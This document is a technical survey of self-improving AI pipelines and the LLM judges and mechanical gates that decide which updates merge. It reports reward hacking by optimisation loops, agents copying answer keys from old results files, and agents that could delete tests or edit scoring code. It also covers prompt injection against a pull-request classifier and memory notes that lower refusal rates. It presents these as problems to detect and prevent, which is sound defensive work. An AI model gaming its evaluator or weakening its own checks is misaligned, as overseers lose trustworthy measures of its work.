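Making the judge answer each question before seeing the proposed answer cut the false-accept rate from 71.9% to 1.2% on a subset of 128 questions. Before this change, the judge already had instructions to solve the problem independently and reject the answer if unsure. Those instructions had little effect, apparently because seeing an answer influenced the judge's own solution. Llama's false-accept rate also fell, to 3.5%, when it had to answer first.

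The false-accept rate is so low because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If a judge independently solves 93% of problems, its false-accept rate can't exceed 7%. So a judge that solves 93% of problems but accepts 72% of wrong answers can't be solving the problems independently, even if its explanations suggest otherwise.

Zhou also tried hiding the answer from the judge completely. On the full test set, this judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used its verdicts as the training target, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The remedy prevented false progress, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

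Requiring the judge to write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task and there is an answer to compare. Zhou saw the first limitation in a programming experiment. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the same model was the judge, the gap between its acceptance rate and the share of chosen solutions that passed hidden tests grew from 20 percentage points with one solution to 59 with 16. About 29% of the chosen solutions passed, compared with 27% of solutions picked at random. Writing a solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the smaller judge, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

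Most updates have no single correct answer to compare against. Two good versions of a documentation page, for example, may share almost no sentences. The nearest equivalent would be for the judge to list the facts the page must contain, or write the tests the code must pass, before it sees the update. Zhou mentions this kind of extension but leaves it to future work.

The experiments also used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies use to review code. Most of the evidence comes from school mathematics, with reasoning switched off to keep accuracy low. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two, so drift in such a loop is a serious possibility but not certain. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these problems and leave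 less room for a gap, but it may often be wrong again if a team gives it harder work.

### Three incidents in working pipelines

Wahi's field report contains three cases in which a loop followed a faulty score. The judge was at fault in only one of them.

The first pipeline was tuning a judge of code quality to match human ratings on a five-point scale. The judge's ratings were off by 0.96 points on average. The model that rewrote the judge's prompt proposed replacing all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. With nothing to score against, the judge returned prose with no ratings. The program that read the ratings recorded a 3 for everything instead of reporting an error. The human ratings happened to be closer to a constant 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell to 0.92. The pipeline promoted the emptied prompt as the best version, and only a human inspection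 caught it.

Because of the loading bug described earlier, the contract-review pipeline had labelled a contract compliant even though it lacked tax clauses required by law. The system under test flagged the omission, but the judge relied on the label and marked the finding as a false alarm. Without a loop, the bug would have produced only this one wrong mark. But the loop treated the correct finding as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt. The score went up, and the system could no longer catch a real violation.

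In a third pipeline, a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human experts and gave heavy weight to certain terms. The loop added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Nobody had given the loop information about how the judge weighted terms. The passage broke no rules, and a reader who saw only the scores would have thought the change was a great improvement.

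The 23.1% and 80.0% apparently come from one of the compliance sets, each of which had fewer than 20 cases. No set that small can produce both percentages, so the number of scored cases probably changed between the two measurements, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The first two incidents show that the proxy includes everything that affects the score, such as the labels and the program that reads the judge's output. Wahi's agents also copied answer keys left in their working folders, but that is a leak and needs different defences.

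### How retries teach the writer

A pipeline that returns rejected updates for revision gives the writer information about the judge. If the judge rejects an update because it doesn't explain how it handles errors, the writer can fix the error handling or add a paragraph claiming that the errors are handled. Either change addresses the objection, but adding the paragraph takes less work.

Retries raise the false-accept rate even if the writer learns nothing from them. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of defective updates, and the writer rewords a rejected update without fixing the defect. If each new version has the same 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A pipeline with no limit on retries would eventually merge nearly every such update.

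The real risk may be lower or higher than this calculation gives. Pipelines use retries because some lead the writer to fix the defect. But if the writer can see the earlier objections, later versions should have a better than 30% chance of passing even if the defect remains. Wahi caps retries at three partly for this reason, but describes the cap as only a partial remedy.

A team can find out which is happening by recording how many attempts each update took to pass and having people inspect some updates from each group. If updates accepted on the third attempt are defective much more often than those accepted on the first, the retries are mostly teaching the writer to satisfy the judge. The comparison is imperfect because difficult updates are more likely to need several attempts.

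### What the scores look like after drift

Suppose that after months of optimisation the pipeline in the running example still produces 100 defective updates per 1,000, but the judge now accepts 90% of them instead of 30% because they have become more convincing.

| | At the start | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Good updates accepted | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Defective updates accepted | 30 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
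| Share of all updates accepted | 88.5% | 94.5% |
| Share of merged updates that are defective | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| True share of proposals that are good | 90% | 90% |
| Share reported by the original correction | 90% | 99% |

The judge now barely reduces the share of merged updates that are defective, which is 9.5% with the judge and would be 10% without it. But the acceptance rate, the number the team sees most often, has risen by six percentage points, so the writer appears to have improved.

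The correction described earlier makes this worse. It still uses a false-accept rate of 30%, so it gives (0.945 − 0.30) / 0.65, or about 0.99. Every additional accepted update is counted as evidence that the proposals have improved. If the false-accept rate rose to 95%, the judge could not tell good updates from defective ones, but the corrected estimate would be that 100% of proposals were good.

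Only labels for recent updates can show that the false-accept rate has risen. The judge hasn't changed, so if it were run again on the original labelled updates, it would still accept about 30% of the defective ones. Counting errors by type helps when only the mix of defects changes, but it is less useful here because even the types the judge used to catch may have become harder for it to recognise.

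### Slow losses through noise

A loop can also get worse without exploiting any weakness in its judge, because a small test set often can't distinguish a slightly harmful update from a harmless one.

Wahi's pipeline keeps an edit if the share of test cases that the system passes does not fall. Suppose there are 50 cases, the current prompt passes 80% of them on average, and an edit lowers the true pass rate to 78%. The edit costs one case in 50. If the results vary independently from run to run, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is

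√(50 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.78 × 0.22) ≈ 4.1 cases

The noise is about four times as large as the loss. If the pipeline tests both versions afresh, the worse one scores at least as well in roughly 45% of comparisons. An edit that raises the pass rate to 82% would score at least as well about 65% of the time, so the rule favours good edits only slightly.

Wahi's reruns were steadier than this, because a system tends to pass or fail the same cases each time. But the 50 cases are only a sample of the work the system will do. Suppose the edit breaks 6% of all possible cases and repairs 4%, and every case gives the same result each time. In about 41% of random samples of 50 cases, the edit would repair at least as many cases as it breaks, and repeated runs on the same sample would not correct this.

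Losses like these can add up. If ten edits would each cost two points and 45% of them are accepted, the pass rate falls from 80% to about 71%. Each version was compared only with the one before it, and each comparison looked acceptable. Comparing the final version with the original is much more likely to reveal the drop, because a version with a true pass rate of 71% would score at least as well as the original in only about one comparison in six. The team should therefore compare every new version with a fixed old version as well as with its predecessor. It should also run the old version several times, since a single recorded score may be high or low by chance.

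Experiments confirm that loops accept many useless or harmful edits, but the measured drop in quality varies. *PACE* (2026) tested loops that kept any edit that raised the score. These loops accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were not improvements. Accuracy on unseen cases fell by 4.9 points on the weakest of three models, while the strongest had no overall loss.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small models rewrite their own instructions. In exploratory runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first were improvements, and one set of loops seemed to lose accuracy. That loss did not reappear in the main study, for which Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance. With 16 test cases, the loops ended only 0.6 points below where they started on a set of banking questions, well within the margin of error, but the loops'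 own scores had risen by 12.5 points.

That result suggests a loop is more likely to report progress it hasn't made than to collapse. One possible reason is that these loops reused the same test cases, so an instruction that got a lucky score was hard for later ones to beat. This would keep out harmful rewrites, but also some real improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) warns that when cases are reused, edits can also come to fit those particular cases, and that a harmful edit that passes can hold back later versions.

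Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive evidence in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They retested every version produced by 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, running each task eight times. By the loops' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. On retesting, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

The loops had good ideas to choose from. In separate tests, Zeng and colleagues collected 100 candidate sets of instructions and found that some helped. But choosing between two candidates by a single test run identified the better one only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language-model judges that read the full record of the agent's work were right 45% to 49% of the time. Terminal-Bench is an especially noisy benchmark, so selection may work better on other tasks.

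Noise also favours edits that exploit flaws in the scoring over edits that make real improvements. The gain from an edit that helps with a few cases may be too small to detect, while an edit that exploits a flaw can raise the score on nearly every case. Zeng and colleagues examined large reported gains on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually matched the answer format the scoring program expected, or exploited a difference between the benchmark version in use and the official one. When they repaired the scoring, the typical gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Most of these scores came from programs rather than language-model judges, so replacing the judge with code would not by itself remove the problem.

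Researchers have proposed stricter rules for accepting edits. *SAGE* (2026), for example, compares two versions case by case and keeps an edit only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Such rules let through far fewer useless edits. But the rules Hu and Tang tried produced final versions no better than those from simply keeping whichever version scored higher, partly because a strict rule also rejects real improvements that are too small to prove.

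Measuring the loop's overall progress was easier than judging each edit. Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 cases that the loop had never used. This removed the average overstatement from loops with 16 test cases and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size could still hide a small loss, and they estimate that detecting a change of a few points would take several hundred unused cases.

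## Adding checks the judge cannot overrule

Once a loop has learned to satisfy its judge, the judge may accept nearly every defective update. To keep rejecting them, the pipeline needs checks whose results don't depend on how convincing an update looks. Wahi gives such mechanical checks priority over the judge, so an update that fails one is rejected even if the judge approves it. An update that passes them still needs the judge's approval.

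In the running example, the judge came to accept 90 of every 100 defective updates. Suppose the team adds tests that reject 60 of those 100 and none of the good updates. If the judge accepts 90% of the other 40, then 36 defective updates merge instead of 90. Even if the judge accepted everything, only 40 would merge. But the loop can still drift towards defects the tests don't cover, and then more than 40 could merge.

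### The order of the gates and their cost

An edit in Wahi's prompt-rewriting pipelines stays only if it passes three gates: mechanical checks, the judge, and a re-run of the training cases. Because all three are required, their order mainly affects the cost of running them.

| Gate | What it does | Approximate cost | Can another gate overrule its approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks | count edits and search the added text | negligible | yes, any later gate can still reject |
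| Judge | reads the edit and its context | 10,000 tokens | yes, a mechanical rejection or a lower pass rate |
| Re-running the cases | measures the pass rate with the edit in place | tens of millions of tokens | no, it decides whether the edit stays |

In a run with 100 cases, diagnosing the failures, drafting an edit and judging it used about 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while running the cases used about 45 million and took up most of the 14-minute cycle. Leaving out the judge would therefore save almost nothing, while leaving out the re-run would save nearly everything but remove the only gate that measures what the edit does.

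*Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports that one such test cost $8.22 and took 57 minutes. The new version scored 0.944 on the tasks available during development, against 0.927 for the current version, and both scored 1.000 on held-out tasks. The gate still rejected the new version because it cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5. The right decision depends on how much the team values a small gain, so people should set such limits before they see the candidates.

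### Sandboxing and the answer-key incident

Wahi describes five layers of protection: sandboxing, separated roles, mechanical limits on edits, frozen holdouts and canary cases. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what a program can read and change. Wahi added one after agents cheated on their tests.

In the early runs, the agents could use file tools, and their working folders still contained results from previous evaluations. An agent that found its task ambiguous would list the folder, open an old results file and copy the expected answer to the current case word for word. Agents that did this passed 47 of 47 contract-analysis cases.

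The expected answer for one of those cases mistakenly called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal compliance violation. No sensible reading of the contract leads to that answer, so passing the case showed that the agents had seen the answer key. With the old results deleted and the file tools removed, the same system passed 32 of 47 cases (68.1%). On six sets of cases, the cheating runs all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

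The difference may slightly overstate the cheating, because removing the file tools also kept the agent from reading files it was supposed to read. In one clean run, four cases timed out because the agent's prompt included a command to read a reference file it could no longer open. Adding an instruction not to look for files fixed only two, because it came after the original command. Moving the new instruction to the top of the prompt and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

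A sandbox stops leaks only through the routes its builders closed. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a more thorough arrangement for agents that search for solutions to assigned problems. The scoring program is never in the agent's container (an isolated environment for running software), and the version history the agent can read never contained it. A server copies the agent's solution and scores the copy in a separate container, normally without network access. The agent's container keeps a network connection because the agent has to reach its language model. The system removes the agent's web tools, but it only instructs the agent not to look up results online.

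### Separated roles and limits on edits

Separating roles prevents any one component from proposing, approving and applying the same change. In Wahi's pipeline, one model diagnoses the failures, another writes the edit and a third judges it. None of the three has tools, and each starts every iteration with no memory of earlier ones. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved edits.

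This arrangement would have kept the answer key from the writer, but it does not make the models' mistakes independent. The models all came from one family, and the writer can still learn from retries what the judge tends to approve. The coordinator can also do everything the others can't. If a language model runs it, ordinary code should decide whether an edit has passed, so that the model can't skip a check.

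The mechanical limits apply to the text of each edit. The pipeline rejects an edit that

- changes more than two instructions, or five if the diagnosing model has called for a larger restructuring
- adds more than one example
- tells the system to read files, search, run commands or call outside services
- leaves a prompt that the program can't parse, or changes the task or the required output format.

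These rules prevent sudden rewrites and some kinds of breakage, but an update can add a single harmful sentence without violating them. The search for forbidden instructions uses a list of phrasings, so it misses instructions worded in unexpected ways. The higher limit of five edits is less firm than the other rules because it depends on a model's opinion.

Wahi has the judge look for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case. Code could do this simple check better, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' pipeline uses code for a similar search.

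A harder problem is telling a general rule from one that only fits the test cases. Suppose an edit adds a rule that no contract term may exceed twelve months. The limit might come from a published standard, or the writer might have inferred it from three failing cases that all had longer terms. The wording would be the same either way, so no search of the text can show where the limit came from. The pipeline can require the edit to cite a source, but a person or a model still has to check that the source supports the rule.

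### Frozen holdouts and canary cases

Wahi freezes the holdout described earlier, so the same cases stay hidden throughout a run. If the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate doesn't, the pipeline records a warning.

Testing edits on a holdout catches those that only suit the training cases, provided the holdout is big enough. Seven of Wahi's ten sets had no holdout because they had fewer than 20 cases. Most of the other sets had holdouts of four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 percentage points.

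The best evidence comes from the 100-case set, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this match unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and a rerun alone can change the score by one case. The held-out result is some evidence that the gain was real, but it can't establish how large the gain was.

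Like any reused test cases, a holdout becomes less reliable if the team keeps choosing versions by their scores on it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore forbids accepting a change based only on old test cases.

After the answer-key incident, Wahi began deliberately planting impossible cases, known as *canary cases*. Passing one triggers an alarm no matter how the agent did it, so canary cases can reveal leaks nobody anticipated, including holes in a sandbox built to prevent known kinds of cheating.

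Passing the canary case is a better sign of copying than the perfect score Wahi treats as the alarm. An agent that copied only some answers would not get a perfect score. If it copied a third of them at random, one canary case would miss it about 67% of the time, and three would miss it about 30% (0.67³). An agent could also recognise the canary cases and fail them on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

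Canary cases need to stay out of the feedback sent to the writer. Otherwise the loop will try to fix the failed canary and may add an absurd rule to pass it. The team should also use code rather than a judge to compare the output with the canary's arbitrary expected answer, because a lenient judge might pass an honest wrong answer and set off a false alarm.

### What the gates rejected

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversions in about fifty iterations.

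| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the scoring criteria with a placeholder | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The first row contains the six harmful edits mentioned earlier. The judge had approved all six, and they had also passed the mechanical checks. Only re-running the cases revealed the harm. If the drop from 88.9% to 33.3% was in the smallest set, which had nine cases, the system went from passing eight to passing three.

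The total of 13 slightly overstates how well the gates worked. It includes the emptied prompt, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human inspection caught it. Both rejections for too many examples happened partly because the writer's instructions allowed three examples per edit while the check allowed one. The pipeline should generate the instructions and the check from the same file so that their limits match.

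The count also doesn't give an error rate, because Wahi doesn't report how many harmful edits passed every gate or how many rejected edits would have helped. In the 100-case run, no gate rejected anything.

### Why a gate has to run the update

The six reversions suggest that a judge can't reliably predict an update's effects by reading it. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in a small controlled study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* Their agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator, which the agent could not see or reach, used features of the page such as its size and the number of steps to calculate how many people would sign up.

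The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them sign-ups stayed the same or fell. A stronger model then acted as judge, with instructions to reject changes by default. It read the whole page, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a second task, where the files themselves showed whether the work had succeeded, the same judge accepted no false improvements.

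The study is a pilot with simulated users, so its percentages won't carry over to other pipelines. The contrast between the two tasks is more useful. A judge may be good enough when the text it reads contains the evidence of success, but if the evidence is elsewhere, a stricter or more capable judge won't help much.

A measured result is not enough on its own either. An edit that removed email verification might raise sign-ups by cutting a step from the process, but the team probably wouldn't want it. The judge's veto is still useful for blocking edits like this, which have problems the measurement doesn't cover.

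### What tests leave out

Tests check only what somebody thought to specify. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how much they can miss. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. Most had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

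In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of a comparison group of human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, so their standards were either stricter than the original reviewers' or just different. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

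The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas developers normally revise a change after review. But a pipeline that merges whatever passes its tests doesn't give the agent a maintainer's feedback either.

Adding tests can catch more bad updates, but it can also reject good ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews SWE-ABS, a project that strengthened the tests in the same benchmark. Of 11,041 submissions that had passed the old tests, 2,184 (about 20%) failed the new ones. But the project first had to repair or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they required details of one particular solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same fault in tests taken from pull requests, where developers often write tests to check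 one specific change. The team should therefore measure how often the tests accept bad updates and how often they reject good ones, as it does for the judge.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, if updates can be any program, no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This is true even if the gate is hidden from the writer. A gate can perfectly judge improvement on a restricted measure, such as performance on a fixed set of cases within a time limit, but accepted updates can raise that score in every round while true performance falls.

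### Tests written by the same model

A model that misunderstands a task may write the same misunderstanding into its tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Seven models each wrote programs to play five Atari games and could rewrite both the programs and their tests over ten rounds. A hidden evaluation measured how well the final programs played.

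All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than a player choosing moves at random. Some models never found a good strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it while their tests kept passing.

The researchers tried two rules for fixing the tests without outside evidence. One blocked edits that visibly weakened the tests, though a model can still add tests that check the wrong thing. The other required each new program to beat a trivial one. On the game Breakout, each rule left four of six models with lower average scores than they had with no protection.

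They express the underlying difficulty as an inequality:

false-reject rate + false-accept rate ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different good and bad updates look in the evidence available to the gate. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart. If TV is 0.2, the rate of rejecting good updates and the rate of accepting bad ones must add up to at least 0.8, so a gate that rejects 10% of good updates must accept at least 70% of bad ones. Outside evidence helps only if it makes good and bad updates easier to tell apart.

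Guo and colleagues supplied this evidence with a hidden test that compares each new program with the current one. The model learns only whether its program passed. If performance clearly drops, the pipeline restores both the old program and the old tests. On Breakout, this raised the average final score of each of the six models, with Gemini-3-Flash rising from 7.9 to 30.0. Showing the models the hidden test's scores made the results worse for five of them and no better for the sixth.

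These averages come from only three runs each, and some varied widely. In a smaller comparison that gave each method the same number of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the model's own tests and restored the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with the hidden test. Most of the benefit in that comparison therefore came from being able to keep the old version. The hidden test was also sometimes wrong. In one run it accepted a program that raised the test score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8.

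*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a related problem in changes that ordinary coding agents wrote to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the change had worked.

A mechanical check can catch tests that pass whether or not a bug has been fixed. The pipeline runs the new test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the new code, where it should pass. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends requiring a test that behaves this way. A test can still fail on the old code for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that did not exist yet, and the check doesn't suit changes that are meant to leave behaviour unchanged.

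### Keeping the gate out of the pipeline's reach

A gate gives no protection if the pipeline can change it. An agent that can't pass a test may be able to delete it, lower the pass mark or edit the program that calculates the score. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that this happens when teams leave scoring scripts and tests writable in the agent's workspace. Agents can also alter or delete local logs, which removes the evidence of what they did.

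The list of what no update may change without human approval already includes the test settings, the judge's prompt and the holdout cases. It should also include the pass mark and the code that reads the judge's output. The pipeline's account should have no permission to change these files or the merge rules, because telling the pipeline not to touch the files is not enough.

A team can divide the work among three accounts. The writer's account can only propose updates. A testing account copies each update into a clean environment and runs the protected tests on it. A third account, which runs no language model, merges the update if it has passed every check. Saved versions and logs belong in storage that the writer can't change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data.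 It also notes that warnings in a prompt don't reduce an agent's access.

The testing account must take the tests from the live version, not from the proposed update. Otherwise an update could include a weaker test and pass it. The pipeline can still add tests, as long as the old ones also run. If an update removes or skips a test, lowers the required test coverage or adds a condition that stops a check from running, the gate should block it until a person approves that change separately. GitHub likewise treats any weakening of automated tests as a reason to stop the merge.

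A passing result should apply only to the exact version the gate tested. If the writer changes one line afterwards, the update is a new candidate and has to go through every gate again. Jarmak recommends recording the test and environment versions with the verdict, so that a later change in either doesn't go unnoticed. Jarmak also points out that a review can record a rejection without stopping anything if the merging account never reads the result.

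The team should test the separation as well as design it. Park and Choi put a secret string on the simulator's private network. Before each run, a trusted program confirmed that it could fetch the string. The agent was then given the exact address and tried to fetch it too, and the run started only if the agent failed. After every cycle, a scan of everything the agent had written checked for the string and never found it. The team could do the same with its hidden tests. It could also try to edit a protected file from the writer's account and confirm that the attempt fails.

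### Text written by outsiders

A judge reads text that its owners didn't write, including code comments and pull request descriptions. This text may contain instructions meant to change the verdict, an attack known as *prompt injection*. No known defence reliably stops a language model from following such instructions, so the pipeline should limit what can happen if an attack succeeds.

Vercel's classifier, for example, labels pull requests HIGH or LOW risk. As Phamous and colleagues describe it, the model has no tools and can't open files or run code. It can return only those two labels, and ordinary code takes a fixed action for each, either approving the pull request or posting a warning. If the model fails, the pull request goes to a person. Phamous and colleagues call this "fail-open", but engineers normally use that term for the opposite, a gate that lets everything through when it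 breaks.

Before the model reads a pull request, the system removes invisible characters that could carry hidden instructions. It also strips images and unsafe links from the model's comments before posting them. The ban on automatic approval for first-time contributors also covers other untrusted authors, such as placeholder accounts. Every time Vercel deploys the system, the classifier must resist three simulated attacks. The whole assessment costs about 5.4 cents per run, or $51 a week.

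These measures protect the rest of Vercel's systems better than they protect the verdict, since an attacker only needs the judge to label a change LOW by mistake. Three simulated attacks cover only patterns the team already knows. Phamous and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past twelve published defences between 71% and 100% of the time. The rule about untrusted authors is therefore more important, because it still applies even if an attack on the model succeeds. The rule doesn't help if a trusted colleague's agent copies hostile text from a website, so the protected paths and tests have to apply to trusted authors too.

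*Least privilege*, giving each component only the access it needs, also applies to the surrounding automation. GitHub advises giving workflows read-only access by default, keeping passwords away from the step that runs the model, and never running the model's output as a command. For changes to live systems, it recommends requiring human approval before acting on the model's analysis.

### Matching failures to checks

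Wahi marks three of eleven failure types as having no mechanical answer, including when a judge ranks a trivial fault above a serious one or rejects a correct explanation because of its wording. The table lists both, along with other failures that a self-merging pipeline must handle.

| Failure | Mechanical check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the expected answers | sandbox and canary cases | a leak that the agent uses selectively |
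| An update breaks the output format | parse and format checks, with a stop on any error | correctly formatted nonsense |
| An update makes known cases fail | re-run the cases and restore the old version | damage outside those cases, or too small to detect |
| An update suits only the training cases | frozen holdout | small losses, if the holdout is small |
| A new test doesn't test the fix | run it on the old code, where it should fail | a test that fails for an irrelevant reason |
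| An update weakens its own gate | protected files, separate accounts and tests from the live version | mistakes in the permissions |
| Outside text manipulates the judge | no tools, fixed outputs and no auto-merge for unknown authors | a wrong verdict on a trusted author's update |
| The judge overrates tidy but faulty work | partial: a maximum score for defects that code can detect | defects that code can't detect |
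| The judge ranks a trivial fault above a serious one | **no mechanical answer** | needs human review of disputed verdicts |
| The judge rejects a correct explanation in different words | **no mechanical answer** | needs human review of rejections |
| A rule looks general but comes from the test cases | **no mechanical answer** beyond a search for copied text | needs someone to check the rule's source |
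| A test case has the wrong label | **no mechanical answer** in general | needs people to recheck labels |
| An update misses a need that nobody wrote down | **no mechanical answer** | needs someone who knows the users |
| A plausible factual claim is false | **no mechanical answer** in general | needs checking against a reliable source |

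## When generated text becomes the source for later updates

No mechanical check can determine whether a plausible factual claim is true. In a pipeline that maintains text, one false claim can also lead to more, because later updates treat the existing text as fact or instruction. A function that returns the wrong value may fail a test or prompt a user to complain. But if an encyclopedia article gives the wrong year for a treaty, the next article about the treaty may repeat the error without causing any visible failure.

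Copying also makes an error look better supported. Suppose 5% of pages are wrong on some point. If two pages were written independently, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time (0.05²). If the claim on the second page was copied from the first, both would be wrong 5% of the time. When the pages agree, a judge comparing them can't tell whether the claim was copied unless the pipeline has recorded where each claim came from.

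### Claims that lose their source

Many agents keep a *memory*, a set of notes that a model condenses from past conversations and tool results for the agent to use in later tasks. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how condensing affects the record of where a claim came from. If a user tells an agent that they live in Seattle, the agent can update the user's profile. If the agent read the same thing in someone else's document, it should ask the user first. But in either case, the saved note may record only that the user lives in Seattle.

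The researchers built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but it came from the user in only one of them. They then tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models saved 26.0% of the unauthorised claims, and about two thirds of those were saved without the information that should have restricted their use.

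Telling the model to preserve a claim's source helps. When the researchers made models keep unauthorised claims, 55.8% of the claims gained authority they should not have had. This fell to 9.9% when the models were also told to record who made the claim, how certain the source was and whether the user had endorsed it.

Labels stored separately from the text worked better still. A model picked out the message that supported each note, and ordinary code turned the sender's role into a label that stayed with the note. In a test of the whole process, the share of cases with an unauthorised action fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The method relies on accurate records of who sent each message. The label shows only what a claim may be used for and doesn't guarantee that the claim is true, since users can be wrong about facts.

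### Agents that rewrite their own notes

If a model rewrites all of its notes at every step, it can lose most of them at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use everyday applications such as email. After 60 steps, an agent's notes ran to 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without any notes.

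The researchers call this *context collapse*. Their example is a single episode with an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet. In their main comparison, that method still did better overall than an agent with no notes (51.9% against 42.4%). Rewriting everything risks collapse, but this does not always cancel the benefit of keeping notes.

Details can also disappear gradually. If each full rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving a given fact, the chance that the fact survives 50 rewrites is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each update instead rewrites a random 2% of the notes, the chance that it survives 50 updates is about 99%.

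The paper's own method makes small edits of this kind. It stores the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes a few new or revised items, and ordinary code merges them into the list. On AppWorld, the method raised average accuracy to 59.5%.

Small edits prevent sudden losses but don't stop the model from adding false lessons. When the method had no correct answers to learn from, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on labelling terms in financial documents but rose from 67.5% to 78.5% on a financial calculation task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that without reliable feedback, misleading lessons can accumulate in the notes.

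### When harmless notes make an agent less safe

A judge could correctly find every note in an agent's memory harmless and still miss that the notes together have made the agent more likely to do harm. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents save notes only from harmless tasks, then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks that the agents completed.

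| Model | No saved notes | With saved notes | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The last column rules out the explanation that a longer prompt distracts the model from its safety training. The researchers attribute the change to the content of the notes, which mostly explain how to get tasks done and hardly ever when to refuse. Giving GPT-4o more notes at a time made it less safe. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

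Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent spent three rounds summarising strategies from ordinary software problems, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less affected. A team can test its own agent by giving it a fixed set of harmful requests after each batch of updates, with the whole memory in place, because checking the notes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

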